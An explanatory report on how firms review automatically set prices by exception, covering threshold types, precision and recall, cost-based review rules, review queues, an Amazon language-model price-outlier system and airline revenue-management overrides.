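# Reviewing automated prices by exception: how thresholds are set and which errors they miss

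## What it means to review automated prices by exception

In exception review, software sets prices and people examine only the ones it flags. Airlines, hotels and online retailers use it because their systems change prices far faster than any staff could read them. Ramakrishnan and Li (2019) report in *Anomaly Detection for an E-commerce Pricing System* that Walmart's online store has more than 1 million price updates a day, plus 100,000 updates to the underlying costs. At 30 seconds per price, a reviewer could check 960 prices in an eight-hour day, so Walmart would need more than 1,000 reviewers working every day to check each new price once.

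Airlines have a similar problem. As of 2020, one large network airline's system controlled the ticket offers for more than 6,000 departures a day. If each flight goes on sale eleven months ahead, about 2 million departures are open for booking at any moment, most of them at several fares.

More recent figures for the whole airline industry come from ATPCO, the airline-owned company that runs the database through which airlines share their fares. Its chief executive reported an average of 18 million fare changes a day across nearly 447 million fares (Burgess, 2026, *Charting the course ahead*). In a conference talk later that year, Burgess gave figures of more than 20 million on a normal day and up to 80 million a day during the preceding two months, as airlines reacted to oil prices and geopolitical events (ATPCO, 2026, *Welcome to Elevate 2026*). These totals cover hundreds of airlines and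 include changes that people made by hand, so they overstate what any one firm's software does. The peak still matters for review because the number of changes rose as much as fourfold when conditions were least like the past, and a firm can't hire and train four times as many reviewers in two months.

### How the software arrives at a price

A repricer is software that changes a seller's prices automatically, usually in response to competitors' prices. The simplest ones follow a rule, such as "charge 1 percent less than the cheapest rival, but never less than cost plus 5 percent". Large retailers use more data. Walmart's algorithm takes in competitors' prices, distributors' costs, and prices in Walmart's own stores and on its marketplace, and an error in any of these can produce a wrong price. Other repricers learn their own rule from experience. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in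 *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, cite a finding that 27 percent of repricer companies describe their algorithms as self-learning.

A revenue management system manages a fixed stock that loses its value on a known date, such as the seats on a flight or the rooms in a hotel on a given night. It forecasts demand and estimates what one more seat would probably earn later if the airline did not sell it now. Practitioners call this estimate the bid price. Suppose the bid price is 180 dollars, and the airline's pricing staff have set fares of 120, 200 and 310 dollars. The system offers the two higher fares and closes the lowest. If bookings then come in more slowly than forecast, the bid price falls. Once it drops below 120 dollars, the system reopens the cheapest fare, and customers see a lower price even though the staff have not changed any fares.

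Some retailers also forecast first and price second. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe how the fashion retailer Zalando, which prices around 600,000 products at any time across 25 markets, chooses discounts for its sales events. One model predicts how many units of a product will sell at each possible discount *d*. An optimizer then picks the discount with the highest value of

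LTP(*d*) + α × NMV(*d*)

where LTP is long-term profit, NMV is the value of sales during the event after returns and tax, and α is a weight that managers choose. A higher α means deeper discounts and more revenue now, and less profit over the season.

### The basic terms

Suppose an online shop has 500 toasters in its warehouse, which cost it 25 dollars each and sell for 40 dollars. One night the repricer reads a rival's price with the decimal point in the wrong place and cuts the shop's price to 4 dollars.

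To detect this, the software needs a *comparison value*, a figure to check the new price against. It could be the toaster's cost or a competitor's price, but here it is yesterday's price. The *threshold* is the value at which the software flags or blocks a price. If the shop has set it at a 30 percent change, the toaster's 90 percent drop makes it an *exception*, a case that has crossed the threshold. The software raises a *flag*, a notice that the case is due for review. A reviewer opens it and puts the price back to 40 dollars. This is an *override*, in which a person replaces the software's price, forecast or control with another.

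A *hard limit* is a floor or ceiling that stops a price automatically, with or without later review. A floor at cost would have blocked the toaster's 4-dollar price. With only a flag, the toaster stays on sale at that price until somebody acts, and the shop could lose up to 18,000 dollars (500 toasters at 36 dollars below the right price).

A threshold can fail in two ways. The following week the shop cuts the toaster to 26 dollars to clear stock. The software flags the 35 percent drop although the price is correct, which is a *false alarm*. Later a fault sets the price at 30 dollars when it should be 40. The drop is only 25 percent and the price is above cost, so neither the threshold nor the floor catches it, which is a *missed error*. A threshold of 20 percent would have caught it, but would also have flagged many more ordinary promotions. Sartipi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular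 LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection*, describe the same trade-off in a system they built at Amazon to find prices that are too high. When they require a wider gap between a product's price and the prices of comparable products, false alarms fall and missed errors rise.

*Precision* and *recall* measure this. Suppose the shop changes 100,000 prices in a day and 100 of them are wrong. The software flags 200 prices, and 80 of those are wrong.

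- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really wrong: 80 / 200, or 40 percent.
- Recall is the share of all wrong cases that the software flags: 80 / 100, or 80 percent.

The reviewers check 200 flagged prices, 120 of which were right, and 20 wrong prices stay live. If their *review capacity*, the number of flagged cases they can examine in a given time, is 150 a day, 50 of the 200 wait until the next day.

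A firm can calculate precision from its reviewers' verdicts. Recall is harder to calculate because it requires the total number of wrong prices, including those nobody reviewed. Ramakrishnan and Li report a precision figure for Walmart's live system and state that they could not measure its recall.

Both measures also give every error equal weight. If each of the 80 flagged errors would have cost the shop 50 dollars, and each of the 20 missed ones 1,000 dollars, the flags catch 80 percent of the errors but only a sixth of the potential loss (4,000 dollars out of 24,000).

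### Other ways of supervising prices

Exception review is one of several arrangements, and they treat the same two toaster errors differently.

| Arrangement | Prices a person sees | Toaster at 4 dollars | Toaster at 30 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every price | All, before they go live | A reviewer can reject it | A reviewer can reject it, if they notice |
| Checking a random sample | A few, picked by chance | Probably stays live | Probably stays live |
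| Full automation inside hard limits | None | The floor stops it | Stays live |
| Exception review | Those that cross a threshold | The software flags it | Stays live |

Normann and colleagues describe some hotels where algorithms only recommend room rates and a manager decides, and a large e-commerce firm where algorithms set prices by default and people step in only to overwrite them. The difference can be small in practice, because a manager who accepts hundreds of recommendations each morning without reading them is in effect running full automation.

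Random checks are a poor way to catch individual mistakes. If 1 price in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 200 at random has about an 18 percent chance of finding an error. Random checks are useful for estimating how many errors there are, because they include prices that no threshold would flag.

"Human oversight" can also mean approving totals, a form of review that is not in the table. Birr and colleagues call Zalando's system a decision-support tool and say that it keeps people in charge for reasons of financial accountability. The managers compare whole sets of discounts under different values of α, with the predicted profit and revenue for each set. A single badly priced pair of shoes would hardly change those totals, so this kind of oversight is suited to setting strategy and would need some other check to find individual errors.

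Some firms combine hard limits with exception review. Walmart, for example, blocks some suspicious prices before they go live and then alerts a specialist.

### Taylor's exception principle

Reviewing by exception is much older than pricing software. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor presented the idea to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in June 1903. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1903) called it the "exception principle" and complained that firms used it only here and there, without seeing that it applied to the whole of management.

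Taylor criticized the manager who is "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports" and who initials every page, believing that this keeps him in touch with the business. Under Taylor's exception principle, the manager receives only condensed reports that compare results with earlier ones. An assistant first goes through them all and marks the exceptions to past averages or to the standards, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then take in the state of the business in a few minutes and spend the time saved on broader policy and on studying "the character and fitness of the important men under him".

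Much of this applies to automated pricing. Past averages and standards are comparison values, and a firm that checks today's price against last month's is doing what Taylor's assistant did. The main difference is who selects the exceptions. The assistant had read all the summaries and could mark a figure as odd for a reason nobody had written down beforehand. Pricing software applies tests that somebody chose in advance, and usually nobody looks at the prices that pass.

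Language models make the selection more flexible. The system that Sartipi and colleagues built picks out comparable products, judges whether each is better or worse than the product under review, and gives reasons that a human auditor can check before accepting or overriding the result. Its scope is still fixed in advance, because it looks for prices that are too high, so the 4-dollar toaster would be outside its task.

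Time also matters more than it did for Taylor's manager, who was reading about work already done and could take up a bad result with the foreman the next day. A price is an offer to customers as soon as it goes live. Ramakrishnan and Li give the example of a download code for a computer game, where a wrong price can cause significant losses within minutes and the retailer has no way to get the money back.

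### The argument for exception review

The attraction of the practice is that a firm can leave nearly all of its prices unread and still avoid most of the harm from bad ones. For that to be true, four premises have to hold:

1. The flags contain most of the potential loss.
2. The reviewer can tell right from wrong.
3. The correction comes in time.
4. The corrected price is better than the machine's.

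Evidence from deployed systems, field studies, simulations and documented pricing failures bears on these premises. They depend on one another, because a loss that drops out at one stage is gone for all the later ones. As a rough model, the share of the potential loss that review prevents is

*f* × *r* × *t* × *c*

where *f* is the share of the loss that lies in flagged cases, *r* is the share of that which reviewers recognise as an error, *t* is the share of that which is still avoidable when the correction takes effect, and *c* is the share of the avoidable part that the new price actually removes. Take 80 percent for *f*, 80 percent for *r*, 50 percent for *t* and 90 percent for *c*. None of these looks like a breakdown, yet the firm prevents only about 29 percent of the loss. It also has to subtract whatever its reviewers cost it by "correcting" prices that were right, which the model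 leaves out.

The second and fourth premises look easy to satisfy for the 4-dollar toaster, because anyone can see that the price is wrong and that the right one is yesterday's. If the toaster is priced at 26 dollars, the reviewer needs to know whether the shop planned a clearance. An airline fare is even harder to judge, because the right fare depends on customers who have not yet tried to book, and after departure nobody can observe what the flight would have earned at the fare not chosen. An analyst who overrides the system may improve the fare or make it worse, and it is often impossible to tell which from the booking record alone.

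An experiment by Normann and colleagues gives some reason not to take the fourth premise for granted. In the laboratory, 300 people played a pricing game in which two sellers competed for the same customers. One group could adopt an algorithm and override its price in any round, a second could only hand pricing over to it completely, and a third set prices unaided. When the algorithm played against a copy of itself, it held the price at the most profitable level. People were more willing to adopt it when they could override it, but many then undercut its prices. By the last of the five games, market prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it, and the researchers identify repeated overrides and undercutting as main causes. The lower prices benefited the customers in the game but reduced the sellers' joint profit. The experiment was about competition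 and contained no pricing errors to correct, so it offers little evidence about mistakes such as misplaced decimal points, but it does show that people who can override an algorithm's price sometimes choose one that earns the sellers less.

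## How thresholds are set

The value a check compares each price with determines which kinds of error it can detect. The check raises more flags when it allows a smaller difference from that value.

### The main kinds of threshold

The simplest test compares a new price with the last one and flags any change above a set percentage. It needs only the shop's own price record, and it catches sudden mistakes such as misplaced decimal points and wrong pack sizes. In *Too cheap to be true*, Koller and Schindlar give an example from Austria's statistics office, which checks the shop prices behind the country's inflation rate. A price collector records the price of 15 kilograms of wood pellets instead of 50. At the same price per kilogram, that would look like a 70 percent fall.

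A percentage test compares each price with the last one, so it is unreliable when the last price was wrong. If the 4-dollar toaster stays at 4 dollars for a second day, it passes the test because the price hasn't changed. When the shop restores the price to 40 dollars, the test flags the correction as a 900 percent rise. The test can't check a new product, which has no last price, and it misses errors that build up in small steps and prices that should have changed but didn't. Because of this last problem, the UK's Office for National Statistics (2008), in *The Role of the Tukey Algorithm in Validation Procedures for Prices Data*, suggested paying more attention to prices that had stayed the same for unusually long.

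A fixed floor and ceiling work without any price history. With limits of 20 and 60 dollars, the shop would catch the 4-dollar toaster even on its first day on sale. But every wrong price between the limits passes, and the limits go out of date. If the supplier raises the toaster's cost from 25 to 35 dollars and nobody moves the floor, the shop can sell it for 20 dollars and lose 15 on each sale without a flag.

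Marketplaces also limit the prices their sellers can set. In *Listing deactivated due to potential pricing error*, a thread on Amazon's seller forum, Seller_BjZALyPnGOMLT complained that Amazon had taken down a listing for its high price while two rivals with similar prices stayed up. The item had no reference price, so the seller had no figure to aim for. An Amazon employee replied with a formula for the seller's own minimum price: the item's cost, plus Amazon's fees, plus the smallest acceptable profit. This is one seller's account, but it illustrates that with any threshold, a person who doesn't know the comparison value can only guess at a price that will pass.

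A minimum margin over cost sets a price floor that rises and falls with the cost. It catches sales at a loss, including those that begin when a supplier raises its prices. It fails when the recorded cost is wrong. Suppose a clerk enters the toaster's cost as 2.50 dollars instead of 25, and the repricer adds its usual 60 percent, giving a price of 4 dollars. The margin test uses the same wrong cost, so it also calculates 60 percent and lets the price through. The right minimum varies between products. As Ramakrishnan and Li point out, a retailer may sell electronics at a lower margin than jewelry, so a single limit for both would be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

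Comparing a price with competitors' prices can expose an error that the firm's own records would not reveal. *A Marketplace Price Anomaly Detection System at Scale* (Sarpal, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test for the part of Walmart's website where independent sellers set the prices. The software multiplies a reference price, such as a competitor's price or the manufacturer's list price, by a set number to get a ceiling, and takes down any offer above it. If the reference price is too high, overpriced offers stay up, and if it is too low, the software removes reasonable ones. These errors often come from matching the wrong products. A book has an ISBN that identifies it exactly, but a T-shirt usually has no such number, so the software may compare it with a different shirt.

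A competitor test also misses errors when the price and the comparison value share a source. The 4-dollar toaster price arose because someone misread a rival's price, and a test that uses the same misread figure shows no gap. Errors can also go unnoticed when a whole group of prices is wrong. Koller and Schindlar, who compared groups of products with other groups that had behaved similarly in the past, note that if price collectors overlook a rise in government fees everywhere, no single fee stands out.

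Another approach takes account of how much a product's price normally moves. The software calculates

*z* = (new price − average past price) / standard deviation of past prices

and flags the price if *z* is above 3 or below −3, for example. If the toaster has averaged 40 dollars with a standard deviation of 2 dollars, the wrong price of 30 dollars gives a *z* of −5. This test therefore catches the error that got past the 30 percent limit. Ramakrishnan and Li found that it produces many false alarms for online prices, which often swing widely for good reasons.

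Old errors can weaken the test as well. Take 29 ordinary days for the toaster and one day at 4 dollars. The average falls to 38.80 dollars and the standard deviation rises to about 6.75 dollars, so a price of 30 dollars is now only 1.3 standard deviations below the average and passes. Statisticians reduce this problem by trimming extreme values before they calculate the limits. In the UK's version, the software takes the ratio of each new price to the old one, sets aside the highest and lowest 5 percent for investigation, and drops the prices that have not changed. It then calculates

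upper limit = *M* + 2.5 × (*M*ᵤ − *M*)

lower limit = *M* − 2.5 × (*M* − *M*ₗ)

where *M* is the average of the remaining ratios, *M*ᵤ is the average of those above *M*, and *M*ₗ is the average of those below it. If *M* is 1.02, *M*ᵤ is 1.10 and *M*ₗ is 0.96, the limits are a rise of 22 percent and a fall of 13 percent. They move with the market, which is useful when many prices are rising at once. The method can still treat rises and falls unequally. The Office for National Statistics found that it could reject more rises than falls and so push measured inflation down.

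The table below applies these tests to three toaster prices. The usual price is 40 dollars, the cost is 25 dollars, and the rival charges 40.40 dollars.

| Test | 4 dollars (wrong) | 30 dollars (wrong) | 26 dollars (right, a clearance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of more than 30% | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Floor of 20 dollars | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Less than 10% over cost | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| More than 20% below the rival | Pass, because the rival's price is misread too | Flag | Flag |
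| More than 3 standard deviations from the average | Flag | Flag | Flag |

None of the tests flags both errors and passes the clearance price. A combined error score tries to do better by adding up the evidence from several comparisons. One that Ramakrishnan and Li describe is

*A* = Σ (*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*)² / *σᵢ*²

Each *xᵢ* is the logarithm of the ratio of a price to the product's cost. The price can be, for example, the current price, the average past price or a competitor's price. *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the average and standard deviation of *xᵢ* for similar products. Three values that are each 2 standard deviations from their averages give a score of 12, which would exceed a threshold of 9, although none would fail a 3-standard-deviation test alone.

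The combined score can also catch the mistyped cost of 2.50 dollars. The current price divided by the cost looks normal, but the past price and the competitor's price are now about ten times too high relative to the cost. The score misses errors on which all the figures agree, such as a listing for a pack of six when every price and cost in the system is for a single item. It also measures how unusual a price is rather than how likely it is to be wrong, so a genuine clearance can get a high score. A retailer can train a model on past errors to learn the difference, but Ramakrishnan and Li warn that such a model may miss kinds of error it wasn't trained on.

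### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a retailer makes 1,000,000 price changes in a day and 0.1 percent of them are wrong, the share Ramakrishnan and Li assumed in their tests. If the detector catches 90 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of the correct prices, it flags 900 wrong prices and 9,990 correct ones.

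| | Wrong prices | Correct prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8 percent. In general,

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

where *b* is the share of all prices that are wrong, *R* is recall, and *F* is the share of correct prices that the detector flags. If 1 percent of the changes were wrong instead of 0.1 percent, the same detector would have a precision of 48 percent. A firm that reduces its pricing errors therefore makes its flags less reliable, unless it improves the detector too.

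Suppose the firm can review 200 cases a day. One day's flags would take 54 days to review. If the reviewers pick 200 at random, they will find about 17 of the 1,000 errors, even though the detector's recall is 90 percent. Even a perfect detector would raise 1,000 flags, and the reviewers would reach only 200 of them.

*Partial VOROS* (2025), a paper on choosing alarm systems for settings such as hospitals, requires that true flags plus false alarms not exceed the number of alerts staff can handle. Under that limit, a detector with lower recall can be the better choice. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 40 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the correct prices. It raises 400 true flags and 100 false alarms. Reviewers who check a random 200 of these 500 flags find about 160 errors, more than nine times as many as before.

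Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, analyse the same effect in health care and other services. In their model, an algorithm flags people who may need help, which makes them more likely to ask for it, and the service fills its places at random from those who ask. Flagging too few people leaves places empty, while flagging too many lets people with less need take places from those with more. In one of their examples, 100 people differ in need, and flagging raises the chance that a person asks from 10 to 60 percent. The best policy is to flag the neediest 60 percent when there are 40 places, but only the neediest 30 percent when there are 10. In a simulation using sepsis-warning data from eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40 percent of the benefit that the best threshold achieved. A pricing team has an advantage over these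 services because it can sort its flags before reviewing them.

The Office for National Statistics' checks on its price data are an example of low precision. When the office examined them, it was collecting more than 100,000 shop prices at a time. One set of tests, mostly a percentage-change limit, flagged about 2,000 of them, and the method with trimmed averages flagged about 4,000 more. Staff checked all of the first group and half of the second, and accepted about 100 prices for each one they rejected. Collectors had noted these prices down in shops, and their handheld computers had already caught some mistakes, so the share of errors in a retailer's own system may be quite different.

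The office had been leaving flagged prices out of the index unless somebody confirmed them. Because so many turned out to be right, it stopped assuming flagged prices were wrong and retrained its staff to accept a price unless they had firm evidence against it. A retailer that automatically blocks every flagged price can have the same problem. If most flags are false alarms and nobody has time to clear them, the blocks mainly stop correct prices.

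Low precision can still be acceptable when each check is quick. Koller and Schindlar say that most of the changes their software flags are correct, but they prefer the extra work to missing an error because revising a published inflation figure takes a lot of time. To decide whether the extra reviews are worthwhile, a firm has to compare the cost of a review with the loss it might prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

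Let *p* be the probability that a price is wrong, *D* the loss it will cause if nobody reviews it, *L* the part of that loss a review would prevent, and *c* the cost of the review. *L* is usually smaller than *D*, because reviewers fail to recognise some errors and reach others late. The expected costs are:

- without a review: *p* × *D*
- with a review: *c* + *p* × (*D* − *L*)

The review is the cheaper option when *c* + *p*(*D* − *L*) is less than *pD*, which simplifies to

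*p* × *L* > *c*

The firm should review a price when the probability that it is wrong (*p*) times the loss a review would prevent (*L*) exceeds the cost of the review (*c*). Dividing by *L* gives the threshold for the probability, so the firm reviews the price when *p* > *c* / *L*.

In decision theory, the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely possibility. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this principle for software that sorts cases into two classes. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost much more than an annoyed customer.

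For the toaster at 30 dollars, *D* is 5,000 dollars if the shop sells all 500 at 10 dollars below the right price. If a review comes in time to prevent half of that, *L* is 2,500 dollars. Sartipi and colleagues roughly estimate that a review costs 3.33 dollars per product, based on an auditor who earns 10 dollars an hour and checks three products in that time. A review is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.13 percent, which is barely higher than the chance for a price picked at random. If the shop has only one toaster left, *L* is 5 dollars and the chance has to be above 67 percent. The price and its error score are the same in both cases, so a percentage limit gives the same result, even though the price deserves a review in the first case and probably doesn't in the second.

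The rule often appears in a slightly different form. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which is about computer-security alerts, gives the threshold as

*t** = *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

where *C*_FP is the cost of a false alarm and *C*_FN is the cost of a missed case. This agrees with *c* / *L* as long as *C*_FN is the *extra* cost of missing an error compared with reviewing it, or *L* − *c*. If a firm puts in the whole of *L*, the threshold for the last toaster comes out at 40 percent instead of 67. Elkan warns against this kind of mistake, in which people measure different costs from different starting points.

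A flag may also do harm when the price is correct, for instance if the software blocks the price until somebody has looked at it. Call that cost *h*. The condition becomes *pL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*, or

*p* > (*c* + *h*) / (*L* + *h*)

If delaying a correct toaster price costs the shop 100 dollars in lost sales, the threshold for the 500 toasters rises from 0.13 percent to about 4 percent. A shop that follows the rule would therefore set a higher threshold for blocking a price than for flagging it and leaving it live.

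All of this requires *p* to be a real probability. If the software gives a thousand prices a 10 percent chance of being wrong, about a hundred of them should be wrong. A number of standard deviations or a combined error score is not a probability, so the firm has to check past cases to see how often prices with each score were wrong.

A trained model can also overstate the chance of an error, because developers often train on data with far more errors than occur in live use. Elkan derives a correction, which is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose half of the training examples were wrong prices, and the model gives a price a 90 percent chance of being wrong, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 price in 1,000 is wrong in live use, the odds before looking at the price are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 1/999 gives corrected odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9 percent. The correction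 assumes that only the share of errors has changed since training, not what wrong or right prices look like.

### When the queue sets the threshold

The cost rule assumes that the firm can carry out every review that is worth its cost. If it can review only 200 prices a day, it should rank the flagged prices by *p* × *L*, the expected loss that a review would prevent, and review the top 200. Any other choice would prevent less expected loss. For example, if reviewers check a case worth 100 dollars and leave out one worth 300, swapping the two saves another 200 dollars. The threshold is then the expected loss of the 200th price in the ranking.

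Staffing and workload determine whether anyone reviews an error of a given size. Suppose a firm ranks cases by expected preventable loss, which is $400 for the 200th case, $150 for the 400th, and $3.33, the cost of a review, for the 3,000th. Under the cost rule the firm should review 3,000 cases, but it can review only 200, so its real threshold is $400. A $300 case would go unreviewed unless the firm had more staff, and doubling the staff would be enough. If the number of price changes instead rose fourfold with the same mix of cases, 800 cases would be worth $400 or more, and the threshold would rise to the value of the 50th case on an ordinary day.

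The firm can also use the cut-off to judge whether it has enough reviewers. One more person, at three reviews an hour and 10 dollars an hour, would cost 80 dollars a day and examine 24 more cases. Reviewing each of those cases would avoid a little under 400 dollars in expected losses, or about 9,000 dollars a day in total. The firm should keep adding reviewers until the expected loss avoided by reviewing the last case in the queue is no more than the cost of the review. This calculation depends on the estimates of *p* and *L*. If the software gives a serious error a probability close to zero, the case falls to the bottom of the ranking however large the loss.

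Statistical agencies have ranked their checks in a similar way since the 1990s. Farwell (2006), in *The General Application of Significance Editing to Economic Collections*, explains how the Australian Bureau of Statistics decides which answers to its business surveys deserve a second look. The score for an answer is

100 × *w* × (expected value − reported value) / *Y*

where *w* is the weight of that business in the survey and *Y* is the expected total. It measures how far the published total would move if the answer were wrong and staff corrected it. In the bureau's survey of weekly earnings, staff examined an answer only if it had failed the ordinary checks and its score was also above a cut-off. The first condition stands in for *p*, and the second for *L*. The bureau chose cut-offs that would select a manageable number of businesses and still achieve a suitable share of the possible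 improvement.

Farwell describes two ways to set the cut-off. If it is fixed in advance, staff can review cases as they arrive, but the number of cases varies. If staff wait and rank everything together, they can select exactly as many cases as they have time to review. Most retailers can't wait, because a wrong price set in the morning does damage before the day's last price comes in. They have to estimate the cut-off from earlier days and accept that there will sometimes be more cases than staff can review.

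Two levels of flag can absorb some of that variation. In one of the Austrian office's experimental methods, a model forecasts a price index from its past pattern and gives ranges in which the true value should fall 95 percent and 80 percent of the time. Staff must check any value outside the 95 percent range. A value outside only the 80 percent range gets a warning, and staff look at it if they have capacity left. Walmart's reviewers can also handle only a fixed number of flags a day, so the company ranks them by potential loss.

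### Amazon's test of language models

Most of the tests above compare numbers and leave the reviewer to decide what the difference means. The system that Sartipi and colleagues built to find overpriced products automates part of that judgement. In the first of its three stages, software finds products with titles and images similar to those of the product being checked (the target), and a language model keeps those whose prices a customer would compare with the target's. In the second, the model rates each remaining product as better than the target, worse, or about the same. The main version of the system uses four criteria for this: build quality, features, brand reputation and quantity.

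The third stage combines these judgements with the prices. A better product at a much lower price is evidence that the target costs too much, and a worse product at a higher price is evidence that it doesn't. Better products that cost more and worse products that cost less are weak evidence, because customers expect those differences. In the version the researchers preferred, a single worse product at a higher price is enough to clear the target. In their example, a $150 wireless mouse passes if an inferior mouse costs $180.

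The threshold is the smallest price gap that the system treats as evidence. The researchers tried three fixed values, each with seven comparison products. They measured precision and recall on 40 products that pricing auditors had labelled, half of them as too expensive.

| Required price gap | Share of 5,400 unlabelled products flagged | Recall | Precision | Share of 185 hard but correct prices left unflagged |
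|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.9% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 52.6% |
| 50% | 7.8% | 0.38 | 1.00 | 76.3% |
| 75% | 2.4% | 0 | 0 | 94.6% |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 50 percent removed all the false alarms in the labelled set, along with about half of the correct flags. At 75 percent, the system flagged none of the overpriced products in that set, although it still flagged 2.4 percent of the unlabelled products.

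Sartipi and colleagues chose a gap of 50 percent as the threshold for their other tests, partly to avoid overwhelming reviewers by keeping the share of flagged products below 10 percent. Of the 5,400 products, a 30 percent threshold flags about 805 and a 50 percent threshold about 421. At three products an hour, reviewing them would take 268 hours at the lower threshold and 140 at the higher one. At 50 percent, the system missed more than half of the labelled errors.

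The labelled set is too small to give precise error rates, and the recall figures suggest that the researchers scored fewer products than the 40 they describe. With 20 overpriced products, recall would have to be a multiple of 0.05, but one reported value is 0.38. Most of the reported values fit a set with eight overpriced products. If so, the system found six of them at a gap of 30 percent and three at 50 percent, and the perfect precision at 50 percent is based on only three flags. Precision would probably also be much lower on a normal catalogue, because half of the labelled products were overpriced by design.

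The headline result, 76.3 percent agreement with human auditors, comes from the 185 hard cases, which Amazon's existing systems had flagged and auditors had then all judged to be fairly priced. A system that never flagged anything would score 100 percent on this measure, so the rise to 94.6 percent at the widest gap does not show that the system got better at telling fair prices from unfair ones. The paper's introduction also calls 7.8 percent the "false-discovery rate", which would mean the share of flags that are wrong, but the results table gives it as the share of the 5,400 unlabelled products that the system flagged. The table must be right, because counting false alarms requires labels.

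The staged method compares well with simpler ones. A model that saw the similar products and their prices but skipped the separate stages flagged 40.9 percent of the unlabelled products, and only 31 percent of its flags in the labelled set were right. The researchers estimate that the staged method costs about 11 cents per product, against 3.33 dollars for a human audit, so a firm could use such a system to sort a long queue before its reviewers start.

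A company would have to reset the threshold whenever it changed the language model. In a further test, the model itself chose how large a price gap to flag. With the same instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 10.4 percent of the unlabelled products, and its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, flagged 24.2 percent. An upgrade like that would more than double the number of products to review, even if no prices changed.

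## Airlines and railways: the exception is an unusual booking pattern

Apart from the occasional mistyped fare, airlines and railways seldom offer an obviously wrong price, because staff draw up the list of fares in advance and the revenue management system only chooses which of them to offer at a given moment. But a fare of 120 dollars can be right for a quiet Tuesday and far too low for the weekend of a cup final. That second error comes from the demand forecast, so analysts mostly look for unusual bookings and doubtful forecasts rather than unusual prices.

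### From the forecast to the fare

Airlines and railways sell the same seat in several *fare classes*, each with its own price and conditions. Many systems use the forecast to set a *booking limit* for each class, which is the largest number of tickets they will sell in it.

Take a train with 100 seats and two classes, at 120 and 300 dollars. Customers for the cheap class tend to book early, and customers who would pay 300 dollars tend to book late, so the railway has to hold some seats back. Holding back one more seat is worthwhile if the chance of selling it later at 300 dollars, multiplied by 300, is more than the 120 dollars the railway could have now. The chance therefore has to be above 40 percent. If demand for the expensive class follows a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the number of seats to hold back is

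*μ* + *σ* × Φ⁻¹(1 − 120/300)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, here 0.25. With a forecast of 40 customers and a standard deviation of 10, the system holds back 42 seats and sells up to 58 cheap tickets.

Suppose an analyst learns of a trade fair and raises the forecast to 60. The system then holds back 62 seats, and the limit on cheap tickets falls to 38. If it has already sold 45 cheap tickets, it closes the cheap class at once, and the next customer sees a price of $300.

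Other systems use the bid price, the least a seat should sell for, which depends on the forecast, the time left before departure and the number of unsold seats. If a higher forecast raises the bid price from 180 to 210 dollars, the system stops selling 200-dollar fares. A passenger with a connection takes up a seat on each flight, so the fare has to exceed the sum of the two flights' bid prices.

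A wrong forecast affects every offer for a departure until somebody corrects it, which can take months. A test for large price changes would be of little use because it would flag the ordinary opening and closing of fare classes but miss a cheap fare that stayed open weeks after it should have closed.

### What analysts can change

A field study published in 2020 describes this work at a large airline that was replacing its revenue management system. One of the researchers worked there as an analyst for three months, adjusting the offers for one itinerary, and then spent more than a year observing the IT department that was preparing the change. Another helped run staff training over four years. The researchers also interviewed four analysts with 2 to 16 years of experience and read the airline's internal documents.

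They found that analysts could intervene at almost every step between the forecast and the sale.

| Step | What analysts can do |
|---|---|
| Fares | Enter a fare for each class and route by hand |
| Forecast for a new route | Pick a similar route, whose sales the system uses until the new route has enough of its own |
| Forecast for an existing route | Mark holidays, trade fairs and seasons, or change the expected demand and cancellations |
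| Bid price | Add an amount, multiply by a factor, or set a floor or ceiling |
| Value of each fare in the calculation | Reverse the system's markdown of cheap fares, which allows for buyers who would have paid more |
| Overbooking | Change how many tickets the airline sells beyond the number of seats |
| Offers on one flight | Block a class, cap its bookings, or confirm passengers on the waiting list |
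| Past sales data | Leave out days with strikes or bad weather, so that they do not distort later forecasts |

To decide when to change the bid price, the analysts compared each flight's bookings and revenue mainly with the previous year's. They used their judgement to tell whether a difference called for action.

The forecasting analysts said that it was hard to tell whether a forecast was correct and hard to predict how the system would react to a change. It was also hard to monitor the effects of a change, because they could not know for certain what would have happened without it. In the train example, if the train leaves with 90 passengers after the analyst closes the cheap class, the closure may have led to more sales at 300 dollars, or it may only have turned away ten people who would have filled the empty seats. The sales record would be the same in both cases, a difficulty that an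 online shop does not face when it restores a toaster's price to 40 dollars.

Having so many controls also makes it easier to leave a bad forecast uncorrected. Under the airline's old arrangement, one department set fares and adjusted forecasts, and a second adjusted bid prices and offers. The second department often noticed the signs of a bad forecast sooner, but it had to ask the first to correct it, which the analysts described as slow and laborious. A person who raises the bid price instead can stop the cheap sales that evening, but the wrong forecast stays in the system.

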